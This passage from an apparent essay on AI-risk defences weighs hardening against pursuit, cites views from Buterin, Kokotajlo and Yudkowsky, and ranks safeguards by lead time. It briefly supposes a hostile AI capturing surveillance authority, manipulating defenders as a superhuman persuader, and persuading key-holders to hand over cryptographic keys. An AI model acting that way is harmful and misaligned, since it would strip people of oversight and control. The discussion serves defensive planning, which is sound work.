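Hardening means making likely targets difficult to damage. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin recommends more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". He worries that a hostile AI would want to capture any central authority with the power to watch everyone. Tracking down every threat also takes great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even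 military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because such weapons depend on enriched uranium. Dangerous software has no equivalent ingredient to restrict.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug finder, they will find many bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their programs. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also argues that cybersecurity probably favours defence. It cites TeX, a complex typesetting program that is nearly free of bugs because its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990. Few companies could stop adding features and still sell their software.

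The same essay explains that good software may not be enough, because many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install patches and check settings. They would remain exposed even if AI found every bug tomorrow. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls for laws to strengthen civil defence and harden critical parts of the economy. Public money would probably make the most difference at institutions that can't pay for their own protection.

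Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where it is feasible, but notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers, because it can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks the best protection against superintelligence is to make sure that the most powerful AIs are on the human side. Some safeguards also can't be installed early. In his scenario, nobody can build AI tools that resist a superhuman persuader until 2028, and by then the leading AI may already be undermining whoever tries.

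Some safeguards installed early should keep working as AI improves. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose safeguards based on limits of mathematics and physics that apply even to a superintelligence. One example is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Nobody can break the code without the key, however intelligent they are, so an AI would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. If three people must consent and the AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of them, it succeeds one time in a thousand. Its chance would be higher if a single argument worked on everyone. Still, each failed attempt may expose the attacker, and the delay gives people time to respond.

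### Would anyone build it in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people install defences early even when they could. Under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, he asked about the lack of an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions, which was one example of this wider pattern. He added that after Covid-19, governments didn't even shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, let alone invest massively in fast defences.

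Plenty of evidence supports his view. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Gordon and colleagues describe how the American retailer Target sped up a planned $100 million investment in safer payment cards after a huge theft of customer data. The PHP project knew about a critical flaw in its software for two years before it released a patch.

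But there are exceptions. DARPA and a sister agency for health research paid for AI tools to repair important software before criminals had comparable tools for attacking it. The memory protection that frustrated the PHP attackers was also years old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. That is close to the tool Yudkowsky asked for, but a deluded person's family can't turn to an experiment for help. People seem to invent defences early sometimes, but to be much worse at getting them to everyone who needs them.

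A government may not keep a promise to install a safeguard, which makes the promise worth less. If the chance that it does is 30%, the promise is worth about 0.9 units a year instead of 2.9. But a government that plans to wait may also fail to act when the conflict starts. If it installs the safeguard in only half the cases where there is still time, having the safeguard in place beforehand is worth 3.9 units a year. Early installation is therefore worth more if governments tend to act late, although it is also less likely to happen.

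### Which safeguards to install first

The table applies the original distribution of conflicts to lead times from documented cases. A low chance in the third column means that installing the safeguard early helps a lot.

| Safeguard | Lead time in one case | Chance of being in time if begun at the first hostile act | What could cancel the gain from starting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup communications | Nearly 14 years | About 0% | High cost, or sharing too much with the main network |
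| Missile shield | 6½ years for the Safeguard system | About 0% | A rival's fear, high cost, new missiles |
| Agreement between rivals | 10 months for the Moscow–Washington hotline | 9% | One side withdraws or cheats |
| National rule on weapons | At least 8 months | 13% at most | The technology outgrows the definitions |
| Update to fielded weapons | 15 days | 46% | The enemy changes tactics |
| Order to stand down | 3½ hours | 51% | Little |
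| Cutting off one system | A little over an hour | About two thirds | Accidental or hostile shutdowns |

Backup communications have the strongest case for early installation, because they take years to build, threaten nobody and are useful in ordinary disasters. Hotlines and other agreements come next. Surrogate goals might rank even higher if they have to be in place before any binding demand is made, but nobody has proved that they do. National rules follow, and then software updates, for which it is more useful to develop the general ability to update weapons quickly than to prepare any particular patch early. Missile shields don't fit into this order, because a late one is useless and an early one may be worse than none if it frightens a rival into attacking.

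The short lead times at the bottom are partly misleading. An owner can wait to give the order to stand down until the day it is needed, but the equipment that responds to it has to be in each drone before take-off.
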